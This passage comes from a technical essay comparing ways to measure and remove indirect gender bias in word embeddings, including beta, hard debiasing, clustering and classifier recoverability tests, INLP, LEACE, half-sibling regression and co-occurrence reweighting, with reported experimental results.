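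Conversely, beta can rise when a method removes stereotyped associations. If a method leaves the gender projections alone but removes enough of these associations elsewhere in the embedding to lower the pair's similarity from 0.40 to 0.15, beta rises from 17% to 66%. This happens because the gender projections now account for a larger share of the remaining similarity, even though everything the method removed may have been indirect bias in the ordinary sense.

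There are partial ways around this. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* computes beta from the original vectors and uses it to judge the debiased ones. Another option would be to debias with one set of gendered pairs and measure beta with a direction derived from another set. The projections would then not be exactly zero, so beta could register a failure, but only to the extent that the two directions differ.

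### Comparing pairs of like similarity

Beta is more useful for comparing pairs with about the same similarity in an embedding that has not been debiased. At a fixed positive s, beta rises with the product of the projections, apart from the small correction for rescaling. At s = 0.40, beta is 17% for words with projections of 0.30 and 0.35, and 1% for two words at 0.08, the average size of the projection for occupations in the 2016 paper. That difference is entirely due to gender, whereas the difference between 17% and 66% in the table is entirely due to similarity.

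A researcher could therefore group word pairs by similarity and compare betas within each group, leaving out pairs whose similarity is near or below zero. The case study instead selects occupations by their position on the softball–football axis, and their similarities to the two sports can vary widely. Publishing s, a and b next to each beta would also let readers see whether a high value reflects large projections or a small denominator.

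Comparisons between embeddings are riskier. For *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram several times on the same sample of Wikipedia articles, varying the number of dimensions. The gender projections of profession words shrank towards zero as the dimensions increased. In a separate check, the average size of the cosine between 1,000 random pairs of words also fell. Direct bias varied more with the training settings than with the choice of text.

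They did not compute beta, but all three of its inputs are cosines, and changes in them need not cancel out. If a, b and s in the main example all halve, to 0.15, 0.175 and 0.20, beta falls from 17% to 11%. A pair of words could seem less biased in one embedding than in another trained on the same text. Rankings may be more stable than values, since Mirzaev and colleagues found that the order of the professions by gender projection was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards. They did not test whether the same is true of the similarity between two professions, which matters just as much for beta.

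## Bias as gender information that can be recovered

After hard debiasing, beta is zero for every pair of neutral words. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether software could still separate neutral words that had leaned female from those that had leaned male, using the same debiased embedding. A clustering method that was not given the words' original leanings sorted 92.5% of them correctly.

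Gonen and Goldberg (2019) concluded that debiasing had mostly hidden the bias. They consider an embedding biased as long as someone can recover the gender associations of neutral words from their vectors. They write that the gender direction g measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it". "Nurse" has a female association because of how people write about nurses, which can affect any of the word's 300 coordinates. Setting the projection of "nurse" on g to zero makes the word equally close to "she" and "he", but leaves it near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

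Gonen and Goldberg dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and worry more about software such as résumé-screening classifiers. If past hiring favoured men, a classifier could learn to give higher scores to résumés containing words typical of men's résumés, or other words with similar vectors, without needing to compare any word with "he" or "she".

### What projection leaves in place

Their key observation is that most pairs of words keep their previous similarity after debiasing, "almost by definition". Every vector has length 1, so a word with a gender projection of 0.30, which is large for this embedding, has only 0.09 of its squared length along g. Two occupations with a similarity of 0.40 and average-sized projections of 0.08 still have a similarity of 0.396 after g is removed. The much larger drop for "receptionist" and "softball" is unusual.

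Female-leaning words keep most of their female-leaning neighbours after the gender direction g is removed. By beta's definition, the similarity that remains is not due to gender. Gonen and Goldberg count it as bias if it still groups words by the gender they were associated with before the removal.

Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge that Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed the phenomenon and named it indirect bias. They object that the 2016 paper did not quantify how widespread it was before and after debiasing, treated it as a minor matter and offered no method for dealing with it. The first objection is fair, because the paper gives betas for about a dozen hand-picked pairs and nothing for the embedding as a whole. The last is a little harsh, since Bolukbasi and colleagues did present hard debiasing as a remedy for indirect bias, though on thin evidence.

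### An embedding trained to be neutral

Gonen and Goldberg also tested GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. Hard debiasing edits vectors after training, whereas GN-GloVe separates gender from other information during training.

The underlying algorithm, GloVe, counts how often each pair of words occurs near each other in a corpus. It then adjusts the vectors until the inner product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. GN-GloVe sets aside one coordinate for gender and adds two terms to this objective:

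J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe error. J_D rewards a large difference on the reserved coordinate between words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition. J_E penalises any projection of neutral words onto a gender direction in the remaining coordinates. The program computes this direction by averaging the differences between gendered pairs, and updates it at the start of each pass through the data. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can then drop the reserved coordinate.

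GN-GloVe reduces the gender projection without eliminating it. Zhao and colleagues trained its vectors on Wikipedia and found an average projection of 0.052 for occupation words, 35% below the 0.080 of ordinary GloVe. Hard debiasing reduced it to 0.019, but GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definition from stereotype. In a 440-item test of which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", GN-GloVe selected the definitional pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe.

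### Five tests of what remains

For each debiased embedding, Gonen and Goldberg measured a word's original bias by its projection on "he" minus "she" in an embedding without debiasing. For GN-GloVe, this was ordinary GloVe trained on the same corpus. They removed the gender-specific words on each method's own lists, which left 26,189 words for the hard-debiased Google News embedding and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. Four of the tests compare the embeddings with and without debiasing:

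| Test | Google News | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with male neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

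The clustering test used the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words. K-means, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest average, split them into two clusters without using the gender labels. A random split would match the labels about half the time.

Some of the words show why this was easy. "Petite", "sassy" and "breastfeeding" were near the top of the female list, and "rookie", "burly" and "journeyman" were near the top of the male list, with "teammates" and "knee surgery" further down. Several of the male examples come from sports reports, so the two clusters may partly separate sport from other topics. The female list also included "mums", a gendered word that the filter missed.

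The second test introduced a measure called bias by neighbours, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male (or female). In the hard-debiased embedding, this share still had a correlation of 0.686 with the word's original projection, so a word that used to lean male is still mostly surrounded by others that did.

Debiasing had its largest effect on professions, where the correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.606 in the Google News embedding. The correlation hardly changed in GN-GloVe.

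The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares the average similarity of two sets of target words to two sets of attribute words. A permutation test estimates how often a random regrouping of the target words would give an association at least as strong. Gonen and Goldberg represented gender with eight female names, such as Amy and Joan, and eight male names, such as John and Paul, because the debiasing methods already deal with words like "girl" and "brother".

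For family and career words, the p-value was 0 in the hard-debiased embedding and 0.000077 in GN-GloVe. For arts and mathematics, the values were 0.00016 and 0.00031, and for arts and science, 0.0467 and 0.0064. All six are below the usual 0.05 threshold, though 0.0467 is only just below it. The paper doesn't give effect sizes or pre-debiasing results, so the tests show that the associations persist but not how much weaker they became.

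The last test is closest to the résumé example. It used the 5,000 most biased words, half leaning toward each gender, and trained a support vector machine on a random 1,000 of them. The classifier had a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, so it could draw curved boundaries. In the hard-debiased embedding, it correctly predicted the original leaning of about 89% of the other 4,000 words. *Second Order WinoBias* later reported similar accuracies.

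GN-GloVe appears to remove more gender information than hard debiasing when measured by clustering, but less when measured by classification, probably because k-means depends on the main divisions in the data, while a trained classifier can use faint signals. GN-GloVe's result is less surprising because its neutral words still have a gender projection. Gonen and Goldberg also do not state whether they dropped the coordinate reserved for gender. The hard-debiased result is stronger evidence because its neutral words have no projection on g.

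All five tests also measure groups of words. They don't score the similarity of individual pairs such as "receptionist" and "softball", so they can show that an embedding still contains gender information, but not which pairs are close because of it.

### Removing more than one direction

If removing g is not enough, one can look for other directions that predict gender and remove those too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, automated this as iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

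1. Label a set of words by gender association.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. For two classes, it computes the inner product of a word's vector x with a learned direction w and compares the result with a threshold.
3. Rescale w to length 1 and replace every x with x − (w · x)w, which deletes the component that the classifier used.
4. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

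Step 3 is the neutralising step of hard debiasing, except that it uses a learned direction instead of g and omits the rescaling. The learned directions are at right angles to one another, so they can be removed in any order, and removing them all is equivalent to a single projection.

Suppose male-leaning words tend to have high values on a coordinate that reflects how often a word occurs in sports reports. After g is removed, a classifier could still use that coordinate to sort many words by gender. INLP would remove the coordinate in a later round, but this would also erase some of the real difference between sports words and other words.

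In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues started with the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding. They selected the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 with almost no gender projection, then ran INLP for 35 rounds. A linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after it, which is no better than chance.

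The other tests gave mixed results. In Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, the overlap between clusters and gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%, where 0% means none. The three WEAT associations were no longer significant, with p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Although linear classifiers could not recover gender from the edited vectors, professions still tended to be near words with a similar original bias.

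Ravfogel and colleagues point out that having male-leaning neighbours need not be a sign of bias. If the neighbours of "chemist" are other science words that originally leaned male, "chemist" will seem male too, even if it is close to them only because of its meaning. Moving "chemist" away from "physicist" would improve the score but make the embedding worse.

They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the ten difference vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, such as "she" minus "he". Linear accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP and 80.7% with the difference vectors. The comparison may favour INLP, because a linear classifier for three classes normally has three weight vectors, so ten rounds could remove up to thirty dimensions. It still shows that the ten standard pairs miss a lot of what predicts a word's leaning.

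### How many directions are needed

Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender. Later research suggests that this number reflects INLP more than gender. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues used one projection to protect against linear classifiers as well as INLP had with 35. Their method also changed words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP had better WEAT scores. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) adds that the number of rounds can change with the coordinates used to express the same information, so it is not an intrinsic dimension of the attribute.

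Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why removing one direction can be enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender. They proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The result holds for any convex loss function, the standard kind of training objective for such classifiers. The "if" part has a short proof. A linear classifier's expected loss is at least what it would be if each vector were replaced by its class average, and if the averages are equal, the classifier would then make the same prediction for every class.

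LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. For two groups of words, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [(Σ⁻¹Δ) · (x − μ) / ((Σ⁻¹Δ) · Δ)] Δ

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, Δ is the difference between the two group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Every vector moves only along Δ, by the amount in square brackets. That amount differs between the groups by exactly 1 on average, so the two group averages become equal.

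Hard debiasing does not guarantee this, because it removes g rather than Δ. If male-leaning words also appear more often in sports reports, the two averages differ in ways that g does not capture, and linear classifiers can use the difference.

LEACE also does less damage than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and a classifier could still beat guessing, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. In another experiment, they erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again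 to 0.158.

### What non-linear classifiers recover

Giving male-leaning and female-leaning words the same average vector prevents only linear classifiers from recovering gender. Suppose every female-leaning word has the value 0 on some coordinate, while half of the male-leaning words have +1 and half have −1. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way guesses the same gender for every word. A classifier that squares the coordinate first can separate the groups perfectly.

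Real embeddings have such patterns. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer, which recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, so INLP passes their classification test even though much of the gender information remains.

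In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues found that non-linear classifiers could still recover gender from both GloVe and BERT with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They tried to prevent this with an erasure method designed to defeat classifiers that use a given kernel. It worked against that kernel but not against others.

Iskander and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, adapted INLP by using the gradients of a neural classifier to decide where to move each vector. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that blocking every non-linear classifier without damaging the embedding is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

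In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured how much erasing gender damages word vectors. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that matches the whole distributions of male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words, not just their averages. They applied it after LEACE to 21,996 GloVe vectors, varying the number of dimensions it kept, and then tested whether a neural network could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words.

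| Method | Dimensions left | Gender accuracy | Neighbour overlap | Agreement with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 200 | 65.2% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 25 | 50.1% | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of the half of the dataset nearest to a word that remains in its nearest half after erasure, averaged over words. Random reshuffling would give 0.50. LEACE preserves almost everything, including nearly all of the non-linear gender information. Bringing gender recovery close to chance required removing 175 of the 300 dimensions, which changed the neighbourhoods considerably. This supports Gonen and Goldberg's claim that the gender associations are deeply ingrained in the embeddings, but the same result would be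 expected if many words lean male or female because of their topic.

Research in 2026 has reduced the damage that erasure does to the vectors. *MANCE* (2026) can be added to earlier erasure methods and keeps the edited vectors close to the region where natural ones lie. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to encode a vector and another to rebuild it from the code and the gender label. The second network receives the label separately, so the code does not need to contain gender, and training penalizes gender information in the code.

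On BERT's vectors for biographies, this reduced accuracy in predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance for that dataset, while accuracy in predicting professions was about 74%. The previous best method reached 56% to 61% on professions at the same level of erasure. Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of gender, the code contains no gender information and loses nothing else. Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of all the other information in the vector, which is rarely true of occupations.

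### Recovery within a group

Gender can also remain recoverable within a subset of the data after a method has erased it from the whole. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that even if no linear classifier can predict gender from biographies across all professions, one might still do so among nurses alone. They therefore trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that blocking linear prediction of a sensitive attribute overall conflicts with blocking it within each task group whenever the attribute is associated with the task. If the attribute and the task each have two values, vectors can meet both goals only by losing all linear information about the task. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models, the eraser LEACE always left some information about the attribute within groups.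 The experiments used images, but the proof applies to any vectors. If sports words lean male, for example, an eraser that blocks linear prediction of gender overall must either lose the linear distinction between sport and other topics or leave gender predictable within a topic.

He and colleagues also warn against the common check of training a linear classifier on the erased vectors and confirming that it performs at chance. LEACE guarantees this result on the data used to fit it, so the result is not evidence that erasure succeeds on other data. Beta has the same flaw after hard debiasing. Recoverability is a better test in this respect because an evaluator can always try new data or a stronger classifier, though this also means that a low score is always provisional.

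### Where the labels come from

The weak point of this view is that its tests rely on the gender direction for their labels. Gonen and Goldberg argue that g is only an indicator of gender association, yet they label words by their projection on "he" minus "she" in the original embedding and test whether a classifier can recover those labels. In a footnote, they describe this as an approximation, used because the debiased embedding has no direct measure of social bias. Ravfogel and colleagues label words in much the same way, as do Saillenfest and Lemberger. If the gender direction gives a word the wrong label, that error counts as bias to be found.

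In the 2016 paper, the she–he pair agreed well with crowd workers' lists of stereotypical words, so the labels are not arbitrary. Using those lists as labels would have made the tests independent of g but left far fewer words to test. The tests also use only words at the extremes, where the labels are most reliable. The 1,000 words used for clustering are about 4% of the study's Google News vocabulary, so the 92.5% result is weak evidence about typical words.

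A harder problem is that labels from almost any meaningful direction might be recoverable after that direction is deleted. If someone labeled words by their projection on "winter" minus "summer" and then deleted that direction, "ski" and "snow" would probably still cluster together, because they are similar in many other ways. Gonen and Goldberg report no comparison of this kind. Without one, their results show that a word's gender leaning correlates with the rest of its vector, but not how much of that correlation comes from stereotype and how much from topic. Others have objected that projection was only guaranteed to work for chosen word pairs.

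For the résumé classifier, it may not matter whether sports words are close because of stereotypes or because they are about sport. Software that can infer gender from them can discriminate by gender either way. But recoverability is too broad a definition of indirect bias, because it would also count the closeness of "chemist" and "physicist" as bias.

Tests that use labels from outside the embedding avoid the circularity but tend to measure something other than indirect bias. Each biography is labelled with the gender of the person it describes, and a neural network could still predict that label with 98.6% accuracy after Saillenfest and Lemberger applied LEACE. But biographies contain pronouns and names, so much of what the network recovers is explicit gender rather than an association between neutral words.

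In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT and fitted a linear classifier to its vectors for gendered words in thousands of sentences. They then measured professions along the resulting gender direction, using sentences like "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The vectors matched the stated gender far more often when that gender fitted the profession's stereotype. The labels came from the gendered words and not from the professions' own projections, so the finding is not circular in the same way. It still depends on a single gender direction, and part of the effect may be grammatical, because Dutch job titles like "loodgieter" are historically masculine forms.

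## Separating stereotype from shared meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, but they attribute the similarity between "mathematician" and "geometry" to other factors, even though both words lean male. Both judgements are sensible, but they rely on knowledge of mathematics and softball that is not in the embedding, which gives one similarity for each pair without labelling its cause.

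The same difficulty affects the goals of the 2016 paper. Debiasing should reduce gender associations among neutral words and keep meaningful associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. Both goals apply to the similarity between "midfielder" and "goalkeeper", so a method can meet both only by dividing that similarity into a part that comes from stereotype and a part that comes from the game. The crowd ratings don't supply that division, because ten workers rated how stereotypical each occupation was and ten judged each analogy, but nobody judged why two words were similar.

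On a third view, indirect bias is a stereotyped association between two words in the text, as distinct from the meaning they share. This is probably closest to what most people mean when they call an association biased, but it is also the hardest version to measure.

### Subtracting what gendered words predict

Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, report that "dancer" has a similarity of 0.27 with "nurse", which leans female, and 0.09 with "colonel", which leans male, in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia. They interpret the closeness of "dancer" and "nurse" as a gender bias that removing one direction cannot fully eliminate, and estimate it with a method from astronomy.

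Faults in a space telescope distort the measured brightness of many stars at once. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, used the other stars to correct the measurement of one. Let Y be the measured brightness of a star, Q its true brightness and f the telescope's error, so that Y = Q + f. The measurements X of other, distant stars contain no information about Q, so any part of Y that they predict must be error. The corrected value is

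Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X]

where E[Y | X] is the best prediction of Y from X. If X determines f completely, this prediction equals f plus the average of Q, and subtracting it recovers the true brightness up to a constant. The method is called half-sibling regression because X and Y have one parent in common, the telescope.

Yang and Feng put a neutral word's vector in the place of Y. Its meaning apart from gender is Q, gender is the error, and words that are gendered by definition serve as the other stars. They made 223 male and 223 female words the columns of a matrix D, and the neutral words the columns of a matrix V. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, then predicts each neutral vector as a weighted sum of the gendered ones:

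W = (DᵀD + αI)⁻¹DᵀV

V̂ = V − DW

Here I is the identity matrix, α is the strength of the penalty and V̂ contains the debiased vectors. They set α to 60 because it "works well in practice". The vectors have only 300 dimensions, so without the penalty the 446 gendered words could reproduce almost any vector exactly, and the subtraction would leave almost nothing.

The method had mixed results on the tests that Gonen and Goldberg designed:

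| Test | GloVe | Hard-debiased | Half-sibling regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 most biased words | 100% | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| Correlation of original bias with male neighbours | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.642 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.680 |
| Classifier accuracy on 4,000 unseen words | 99.8% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Significant WEAT associations, out of three | 2 | 1 | 1 |

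Half-sibling regression weakened the link between a word's original bias and its neighbours more than hard debiasing did. But the most biased words were easier to cluster after half-sibling regression than after hard debiasing, and a classifier could identify their original leaning about equally well after either method.

Some neighbourhoods changed a lot. "Nanny" originally had fewer than 10 male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours, and "warden" had about 90. Afterwards both had about 60. Roughly half the neighbours of "nanny" must therefore be new, but the count does not show whether the words they replaced were close to "nanny" because of stereotype or because they concern childcare.

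Yang and Feng checked whether their method damaged the embedding overall. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose on seven of eight datasets, for example from 0.35 to 0.40 on SimLex-999. This is good evidence that the method keeps most of the embedding's meaning, although an average over a whole dataset can hide losses in a particular topic.

### When gendered words mean more than gender

Half-sibling regression removes only error if the predictors contain no information about the signal. Otherwise, Schölkopf and colleagues warn, it may remove part of the signal too. Yang and Feng therefore have to assume that gendered words contain "little semantic content" apart from gender. This assumption holds fairly well for "mathematician" and "geometry", because words like "sister" and "duke" have little to do with mathematics. It is much less plausible for topics like family and weddings.

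Half the words in D are male and half are female, but the regression doesn't use those labels. It multiplies every neutral word's component along each principal direction of the gendered words by α/(λ + α), where λ is the sum of the gendered words' squared components in that direction. At α = 60, a component shrinks by half if λ is 60 and by nine tenths if λ is 540. For a given λ, the shrinkage is the same whether the direction separates men from women or is common to both.

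Suppose "mother" is at (1, 1) and "father" is at (−1, 1), where the first coordinate stands for gender and the second for family. λ is 2 for both coordinates. With α = 2, the method halves the family component of every neutral word, even a word with no gender component. Replacing the two vectors with their difference, (2, 0), would leave the family component unchanged.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, proposed using such differences. The average size of the inner products between "wedding" and its 200 most similar words was 11.22 in the original embedding. It fell to 4.34 when they regressed on the gendered words and to 7.01 when they regressed on differences between paired words. For "religion", the average fell from 20.27 to 9.85 and 13.59 respectively. Using differences preserved more similarity, but the comparison counts all of the original similarity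 as meaning worth keeping. Weddings have a female stereotype, so some of the loss may be what debiasing should achieve.

Yang and Feng's method also treats any word missing from its lists as neutral, even if the word is gendered by definition. On 40 held-out items from the test of matching word pairs to "he" and "she", it chose the definitional pair 10% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the original embedding and 25% for guessing.

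Ding and colleagues let the analyst state which associations are acceptable, which is more useful than a better regression. Their causal diagrams can include two kinds of intermediate variable between gender and a neutral word. A proxy, such as the difference between "bride" and "bridegroom", transmits gender information that the analyst wants to block. A resolving variable transmits it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. An analyst could list mathematical vocabulary as resolving, and so stipulate that the similarity of "mathematician" and "geometry" is legitimate.

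In their experiments, however, Ding and colleagues chose the resolving words automatically, from adjectives and nouns that correlate with gender. They call this "rather heuristic", and it skips the judgement that the diagram was supposed to record. Their two versions reduced clustering accuracy to 79% and classifier accuracy to 85%, both lower than with half-sibling regression. Lower accuracy counts as an improvement on these tests, but it would fall whether the method removed stereotypes or legitimate meaning.

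### Reweighting the text

George and colleagues change the co-occurrence counts before training instead of editing finished vectors. They give an example of what they call an indirect stereotype. Suppose a corpus uses "engineer" and "handsome" mainly for men and "sentimental" mainly for women. "Handsome" will then occur near "engineer" more often than "sentimental" does, even if no writer thinks engineers are especially handsome. This happens even in sentences without a pronoun, because the engineer is still more likely to be a man.

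In the worked example, "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If p is the rate at which they call female engineers handsome, the overall rate is (2/3) × 3p + (1/3) × p = 7p/3. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, the rate would be (1/2) × 3p + (1/2) × p = 2p. That is 6/7 of the original rate, so the imbalance in how often "engineer" refers to men and women accounts for one seventh of the word's association with "handsome".

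Their method, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), makes this correction throughout the corpus. It gives each occurrence of a word pair a score x, which is masculine, feminine or neither, based on the words nearby. The probability of finding words a and b together is

P(a, b) = Σ P(a | b, x) P(x | b) P(b)

summed over the three scores. BIRM replaces P(x | b), the mix of scores around b, with P(x), the mix in the whole corpus:

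P(a, b′) ≈ Σ P(a | b, x) P(x) P(b)

Here b′ is a hypothetical word with the same meaning as b but no gender association. GloVe then learns its vectors from the adjusted counts.

In principle, the reweighting handles "mathematician" and "geometry" correctly. If "geometry" is equally common near "mathematician" in passages about women and about men, P(a | b, x) is the same for every x and the reweighting changes nothing. An association counts as gender-driven only to the extent that it varies with the gender of the surrounding text. This is a better criterion than a shared gender leaning, which would count the link between "mathematician" and "geometry" as gender-driven.

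The criterion depends on how well x captures gender. Most passages contain no explicit marker such as "he" or "she", so George and colleagues also score every other word by how much more often it occurs near masculine markers than feminine ones. A word like "theorem" might get a masculine score just because the corpus mentions more male mathematicians, so x would partly measure topic.

Suppose two thirds of the contexts of "mathematician" have a masculine score and are mostly about mathematics, while the rest have a feminine score and are mostly biographical. If "geometry" appears in 4% of the masculine contexts and 1% of the feminine ones, its overall rate is 3%. Reweighting the two groups equally lowers the rate to 2.5%, which removes a sixth of the association between "mathematician" and "geometry", even though that association has nothing to do with gender.

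BIRM can also miss a stereotype that writers apply to an occupation regardless of the worker's gender. If they describe both female and male nurses as gentle, P(a | b, x) is again constant, and BIRM keeps the association between "nurse" and "gentle". The method cannot distinguish this association from the one between "mathematician" and "geometry".

### What the reweighting achieved

George and colleagues tested BIRM with WEAT, using some word sets without explicit gender markers. They compared stereotypically masculine adjectives, such as "handsome" and "forceful", and feminine ones, such as "sentimental" and "fussy", with the ten professions with the highest proportions of men and the ten with the highest proportions of women. They also ran counterfactual data substitution (CDS), an earlier method that swaps explicitly gendered words in the text before training. The table shows median effect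 sizes over ten training runs, where zero means no association and a negative value means a reversed stereotype.

| Association tested | GloVe | BIRM | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words with maths and arts | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.73 |
| Gendered words with science and arts | 0.89 | 0.24 | −0.62 |
| Adjectives with professions | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Adjectives with maths and arts | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
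| Adjectives with science and arts | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

CDS overcorrects the direct associations and barely affects the indirect ones. This makes sense, because changing "he is a handsome engineer" to "she is a handsome engineer" leaves "handsome" next to "engineer". BIRM reduces the indirect associations by 11% to 29%, but the results vary between training runs, and the ranges for BIRM and the original embedding overlap on all three indirect tests.

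In a second experiment, George and colleagues added 32,000 artificial sentences to three million real ones. Each artificial sentence contained a pronoun, an invented adjective and an invented noun, and half of the invented words were assigned to each gender. An adjective and a noun of the same gender appeared together 100 times, 90 of them with the matching pronoun, while a mismatched pair appeared 60 times, split evenly between "he" and "she". Unlike real words, the invented ones have no meaning to share, so any systematic difference between the two kinds of pair comes from the stereotype.

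In these counts, each adjective is equally likely with every noun once the pronoun is fixed, so a perfect version of the reweighting would remove the whole association. BIRM reduced the median effect size between adjectives and nouns from 2.00 to 1.41. The effect size may overstate the remaining association, because it divides the raw differences by the spread of the scores and can stay high after those differences have become small. Even so, BIRM left a clear association where stereotype was the only cause.

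George and colleagues consider indirect associations undesirable only in aggregate, and do not try to diagnose single pairs of words. If "carpenter" is closer to "strong" than to "emotional", they write, gender stereotypes are not necessarily the reason. That position is reasonable, but it means giving up on measuring how much gender contributes to the similarity between two particular words, which is what beta was designed to do.

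### Are the remaining clusters bias?

After hard debiasing, "nurse" remains close to "caregiver", which Gonen and Goldberg count as evidence of bias. Ravfogel and colleagues' objection about "chemist" and "physicist" applies here too, since nurses, midwives and caregivers all look after people. George and colleagues raise a related problem with the clustering tests, which is that it is unclear how dispersed stereotyped words should be, since one can sometimes guess a word's stereotype from its legitimate meaning.

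In *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) found that topic also affects the gender scores of individual words. They used a trained skip-gram model to estimate how strongly each word co-occurs with every possible neighbour, then calculated which neighbours contribute most to an occupation's measured gender bias. The top five neighbours for "nurse" included "midwife", "matron" and "nursing", and the top five for "captain" included "commanded" and "enlisted". "Nurse" is therefore similar to "she" partly because both words occur near "midwife", which is gender-neutral by definition.

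When Rekabsaz and colleagues counted only co-occurrence with explicitly gendered words, the skip-gram scores matched the share of women in 96 US occupations more closely than scores based on vector similarity did. The rank correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.58 to 0.60. The advantage was smaller for GloVe, and it disappeared on a second list of 40 occupations.

This adds to the doubts about Gonen and Goldberg's labels, which also come from vector similarity. If a word's gender score partly reflects its topic, grouping words by topic would recover some of the labels.

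The clusters may still reflect bias despite this argument, because a topical connection can also carry a stereotype. Rekabsaz and colleagues point out that a text might associate girls with pink through words for clothes, and that a measure limited to direct co-occurrence could miss this. They consider the best measure for such cases an open question. Gonen and Goldberg's worry about résumé classifiers applies whatever caused the clusters, but it isn't evidence that stereotype produced them.

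Of the words that remain near "nurse", "receptionist" is stronger evidence of stereotype than "caregiver", because its topical connection to "nurse" is weaker. "Hairdresser" would be a better test still, since it shares a female stereotype with "nurse" but little else. "Paramedic" is a medical job that mostly men do. If "nurse" were closer to "hairdresser" than to "paramedic", topic would be a poor explanation. A few hundred such comparisons would be more informative than another clustering score.

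### What human labels would have to record

Such comparisons require people to judge topic and stereotype separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues came close when they asked crowd workers whether each analogy made sense and, separately, whether it reflected a gender stereotype. Asking the same questions about pairs of words would help, but people's sense of how related two words are may already include the stereotype.

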